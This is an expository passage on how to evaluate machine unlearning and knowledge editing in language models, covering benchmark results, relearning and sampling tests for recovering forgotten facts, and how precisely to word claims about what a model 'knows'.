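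They also compared unlearning methods with two knowledge editors, AlphaEdit and WISE. In-context unlearning puts an instruction to forget in the prompt. NEDS, their own method, trains the model to keep its answers about closely related facts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores in the first four columns mean that fewer questions got the model to state the forgotten fact.

| Method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Several steps | Retained facts | Refusals |
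|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 72.8% | 0% |
| NPO | 63.5% | 59.5% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 93.8% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7% | 46.2% | 28.9% | 34.8% | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| WISE | 32.4% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 22.9% | 59.1% | 9.7% |
| In-context unlearning | 100% | 98.4% | 67.9% | 95.0% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| NEDS | 100% | 100% | 72.5% | 100% | 69.8% | 0% |

After unlearning with NPO, the model no longer gives most of the facts when asked directly, but it still gives them in response to nearly 80% of the reversed questions and 60% of the multi-step ones. A test with only direct questions would have missed this.

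NEDS's near-perfect results include 100% on multi-step questions, which needs the same scrutiny as a score below chance. Some of these questions ask for the country of a film's director, and a model with no knowledge of the film would sometimes guess that correctly. NEDS models never refuse to answer, and the scores don't show whether they write a guess, a fixed substitute or nonsense instead. The column for retained facts is also hard to interpret. NPO scores 21 points higher there than the original model, so the column doesn't measure how many of the original answers survived.

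The two editors do worse than NPO on direct questions and preserve less. An editor can be used for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal, such as replacing "Windhoek" with "I don't know". TOFU's preference optimisation does much the same by fine-tuning on about a hundred wordings of that reply. Efficacy then measures how often the model refuses, not whether it has forgotten the fact. AlphaEdit's models refused in 22.5% of cases but failed to give the fact in 48.7% of direct questions. If both figures cover the same questions, more than half of the apparent forgetting came from answers other than refusals. The model had also failed 7.4% of the questions before any edit.

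When the requested answer is a refusal, it also matters whether the old answer is still there and whether the refusals spread to other facts. The old answer probably is still there, given that Baser and colleagues could bring back most of an edited model's earlier predictions with a trained prefix. As for spread, in-context unlearning refuses most often of the methods in the table, and it scores only 27.3% on facts it should have kept. A refusal that appears for only one person is also a problem. Cho and colleagues point out that conspicuous avoidance reveals to an adversary what the developer removed, while a reference model would give no such sign.

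### Tests that change what they measure

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that current tests can both overstate and understate forgetting. Three of them were among the five creators of TOFU, a standard unlearning test. They found that some evaluations give the model substantial new information, and so may reteach it what it had forgotten, and that many results depend on spurious correlations. They propose that a test should add as little information as possible and take into account the task people will use the model for.

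The first principle is a problem for several of the tests above. A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, and a yes-or-no question about Arthur Weasley's children states the fact being tested. A reference model is a good control because it gets the same help. If a hint raises the unlearned model's score from 10% to 40% and the reference model's from 10% to 38%, the hint supplied nearly all of the information. If the reference model stays at 10%, the unlearned model must have retained some knowledge of the fact. If there is no reference model, the evaluator can give the same kinds of hints about matched facts that the model never saw.

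The metrics also react differently to changes in the model. Dorna and colleagues tested whether ROUGE scores jump when a developer stores the model's parameters less precisely, a change that adds no knowledge. ROUGE scored 0.93 out of 1 for robustness in this test, but only 0.48 in a test of how quickly models regain the facts through further training. Dorna and colleagues also cite work in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so a forget set in English should also have a translated version.

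The easiest way to interpret a low score is to read the answers. People or a judge model can sort the answers to a few hundred sampled questions, from before and after unlearning, into gold answers, refusals, plausible guesses, repeated substitutes and nonsense. The sample should include questions about people who don't exist. If the model used to guess about them and now refuses or writes nonsense, the method has changed how the model handles unfamiliar names in general, and some of the apparent forgetting has nothing to do with the facts in the forget set.

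## Wording the result

Suppose an edited model outputs "Windhoek" when asked for the capital of Namibia. A researcher could describe this result in several ways, some of which are much stronger claims than others.

### Four claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer to these prompts | The outputs, the exact prompts, the decoding settings and the matching rule |
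| It gives this answer across rewordings and samples | New rewordings and repeated samples, with a pass mark fixed in advance |
| It uses the fact in inference | Questions that depend on the fact without stating it, and the model's score on similar questions about facts it already knew |
| The information is in its weights, or no longer is | For presence, an answer that the model could not have guessed or read in the prompt. For absence, failed attempts to bring the fact back, compared with a model that never had it |

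The first claim describes one test, so it belongs in the past tense. The second predicts how the model will respond to untried prompts, so it has to be tested on new rewordings. A model can state an edited fact and still fail the third test, as GPT-J usually did on MQuAKE's combined questions after it was edited with MEMIT.

An evaluator can affirm the fourth claim more confidently than deny it. If a model outputs someone's phone number without search or a hint in the prompt, the number is almost certainly in its weights. Showing that the number is gone is much harder, because the weights may hold information that the model never outputs.

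Deeb and Roger define removal precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the trained model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so researchers try to bring the fact back.

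### Further training on other facts

Deeb and Roger start with facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearn all of them, train the unlearned model again on four fifths, and test it on the rest. The training can't supply the held-out answers, so if accuracy on those questions returns, the model must have kept the information. They compare the unlearned model with the original one after the same training:

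recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for training and 157 held out. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, among unlearned models that had lost little accuracy on other material. They conclude that the methods had mostly hidden the facts.

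The recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 25%, which is chance, the recovery rate is 36% rather than zero. Correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, and the margin over chance is 81% of the original model's.

Two controls support the test. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on held-out ones after training on the others, so the training taught it little about the held-out birthdays. Deeb and Roger also hid certain birthdays in a model while leaving the information in its weights. The model's accuracy on them was 35% after unlearning and 83% after further training, so the test can detect hidden facts, at least in this artificial case.

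When the researchers had added the birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Blind guessing would give at least 25%, so the model may have retained little of the information. This result comes from only one dataset, but it supports the suspicion that facts learned by fine-tuning are easier to remove.

A fact that doesn't return may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss hidden facts that the model stores separately, for example in different layers. The accurate wording for a negative result is that the answers "did not return after training on these other facts".

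Extra training can bring back forgotten facts even when it doesn't cover similar ones. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% on the forget set. After training on 1,000 general instruction examples, most of these versions gave some of the forgotten facts again.

The form of the training examples matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 2 7B unlearned ten authors from the TOFU dataset. The test asked for each author's full name given details such as a birthplace and birth date. The researchers then trained the model further on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about other details of the same authors and included their names. The second asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same format as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, further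 training on the first set brought back no names, while the second set brought names back within a few steps.

These results conflict with the benchmark paper *BLUR* (2025), which concluded that facts return most readily when the new training data covers a related topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that *BLUR*'s training sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, and the best score taken from any step, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored facts about as well as text about the books. Taking the best of many scores also picks up scores that are high by chance, so the comparison model needs to be scored the same way.

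Without a comparison model, an evaluator can mistake learning for recovery. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never been taught about them. The correct answers may share a pattern of wording that a model can learn. A test that requires an author's full name is much less prone to this problem.

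Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, subtract what a reference model gains from the same training:

leakage = unlearned model's gain − reference model's gain.

If the unlearned model rises from 10% to 45% and the reference model from 10% to 25%, the leakage is the difference between the two gains, or 20 points. This subtraction was applied to knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models, but it works for both. It matters most when the remaining facts help a model infer the missing one.

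Some papers report recovery as a difference instead of a ratio. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy before the further training from accuracy after it. This can favour a weak unlearning method. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 25% and another to 45%, and further training brings both models back to 65%. Recovery is 40 points for the first and 20 for the second, though the two models end up equally accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this by comparing methods at points where their accuracy after unlearning is nearly the same.

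### Drawing many samples

An evaluator can also look for a forgotten fact by asking the same question many times. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's most probable answers suggested that it had forgotten. The team then sampled its answers to each question, counted those that contained the expected keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would contain it. That limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

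An upper limit is higher than the observed rate and depends on the number of samples. If none of n samples contains the answer, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

"The model never gave the answer" is incomplete without the number of samples. If none of 20 samples contains the answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a sample contains it is 14%. For 1,024 samples, the number that Scholten and colleagues drew for one TOFU question, the bound is 0.3%.

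Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how the risk grows with repeated attempts. They drew 200 answers per question to estimate the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the fact. A classifier counted an answer as revealing the fact if it implied the gold answer. The table shows some of their results for TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
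|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model was not trained on these authors, yet the classifier counts 62.2% of the facts as revealed in 128 samples. Many of the answers must be guessable, and the classifier may also accept some wrong ones. Only the excess over the reference model is evidence that information survived. NPO removed 69% of that excess at one sample but only 53% at 128, so the single-sample test overstated how well it worked.

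Averages can still hide individual leaks. When asked to name an author born in Tel Aviv, the NPO model produced the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, in 128 samples, while the reference model's closest answer was Amos Golan. An evaluator should therefore examine hard-to-guess facts one by one, even if the model's average is below the reference model's.

The sampling settings belong in the report too. The most important one in these tests was top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At a top-p of 0.2, drawing more samples hardly raised the TOFU scores.

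Sampling also misses facts that other prompts can bring out. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising key words from the question recovered about twice as much as sampling. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses both tests, along with a third in which the weights are stored less precisely, and adds questions that require several steps of reasoning.

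### Choosing the verb

"Knows" should mean that the model's answer is correct and stays the same across rewordings and samples. If the answer is stable but wrong, the verb should be "answers", or "was edited to answer" if the answer comes from a false edit, as in "the model was edited to answer Lusaka". If nobody has tested stability, the verb should be "gave", whether or not the answer was right.

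After unlearning, a report can say that the model "no longer gives" a fact, which describes its outputs without making a claim about its weights. The report should say that the model "forgot" the fact only if the model has passed recovery tests alongside a reference model, and it should name those tests.

### Three phrases and what the researchers measured

Kim and colleagues write that unlearning depends on whether the forget set matches "what the model actually knows". "Knows" is the wrong verb, because their filter tests only whether the model repeats its answers, and the target is the model's own prior answer. A fuller version would be: "Before unlearning, the model answered 300 questions about TOFU's authors, each asked in one wording. We compared each answer with five more samples and kept it if a classifier's average probability of contradiction was below 0.7. We did not require the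 answers to be true."

In work on editing, Liu and colleagues define specificity for questions "whose knowledge needs to be preserved", but their scores only compare outputs. A result could read: "After 2,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B Instruct's most probable first token was unchanged on 46.0% of unrelated questions, each asked in one wording. Before the edits, its answers agreed with the gold answers on 33% of a sample of such questions." The target here is also the model's own earlier answer, which often differed from the gold answer.

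Reisizadeh and colleagues write that almost all existing unlearning methods "fail to achieve true forgetting". For NPO, they could have written: "We asked each TOFU forget-set question in its original wording and drew samples at temperature 1 without a top-p limit. The chance that at least one of 128 answers implied the gold answer, according to a classifier, was 88.6% before unlearning, 74.5% after it, and 62.2% for a reference model."

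### The objection that this is pedantic

Researchers in these fields can reply that "knowledge" is an accepted technical term, that their readers understand it, and that spelling out every test would make papers unreadable. This is a good defence of names such as "knowledge editing". It also justifies using the word in a paper that defines it, uses one measure throughout and repeats the definition beside its main result. Kim and colleagues, for example, define a fact as "memorized" if the model reproduces it consistently when asked.

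The short form also does little harm when different tests agree. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, AlphaEdit's edits scored between 78% and 84% whether measured by exact match, a judge or the multiple-choice test. It is reasonable to say that the model learned most of the requested answers, whichever score is used.

The short form would mislead for RLEdit in the same experiment. Under teacher forcing, RLEdit's efficacy is 93.6%, close to AlphaEdit's 96.2%, so a reader could conclude that both editors teach a model new facts about equally well. By the judge's scores, RLEdit is more than 25 points behind AlphaEdit. On unrelated questions, the teacher-forcing score rises from 38.2% before the edits to 49.2% after RLEdit's, while the judge's score falls from 44.4% to 41.0%. "RLEdit preserved unrelated knowledge" could therefore describe an apparent improvement under teacher forcing or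 a small loss under the judge.

The claim about true forgetting also changes when the unlearning methods are compared with the reference model, which never saw the data. Of the seven methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare on TOFU in their main results, four score below the reference model at every number of samples. Two of those four, LoUK and a variant of NPO, are existing methods that the paper counts among the failures. Their average scores give no evidence that they kept more than the reference model knows, although they may still leak particular facts. RULE-GradDiff scores 4.1%, so far below the reference model's 62.2% that the unlearned model is probably avoiding the answers.

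A paper can keep its short terms without these problems if it puts the full wording in the abstract and beside the main table, where readers get the conclusions they repeat.

### A report on the capital of Namibia

This template describes an edit from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", using invented counts. For unlearning, the evaluator would use a reference model as the target instead of the requested answer, and fill in the row on weights.

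| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The requested answer, "Windhoek", which is true as of October 2026 |
| Prior answer | "Namibia", on 4 of 5 wordings and in 71 of 100 samples |
| Prompts | Five wordings not used for the edit, with no examples, reasoning or web search |
| Decoding | The most probable answer to each wording, then 20 samples per wording at temperature 1 with no top-p limit |
| Matching rule | A judge model reads the whole output and fails any answer that also names another capital. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 answers |
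| Result | "Windhoek" on 5 of 5 wordings and in 93 of 100 samples |
| Unedited model, same test | "Windhoek" on 0 of 5 wordings and in 2 of 100 samples |
| Inference | Right on 3 of 10 questions that describe Namibia without naming it, such as "What is the capital of the country directly south of Angola?" The unedited model got 6 of 10 similar questions about Botswana, whose capital it knew |
| Other answers | Of 1,000 unrelated questions, the model had 400 right before the edit. It kept 388 of those and gained 9 |
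| Information in the weights | Nobody tested whether the old answer can return, so the report makes no claim that it is gone |
| Wording | "The edited model knows that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia. Before the edit, it answered 'Namibia'. It used the new fact in 3 of 10 combined questions." |
| Wording if the edit had requested "Lusaka", with the same counts | "The model was edited to answer 'Lusaka', which is false, when asked for the capital of Namibia. Before the edit, it answered 'Namibia'. It used the requested answer in 3 of 10 combined questions." |
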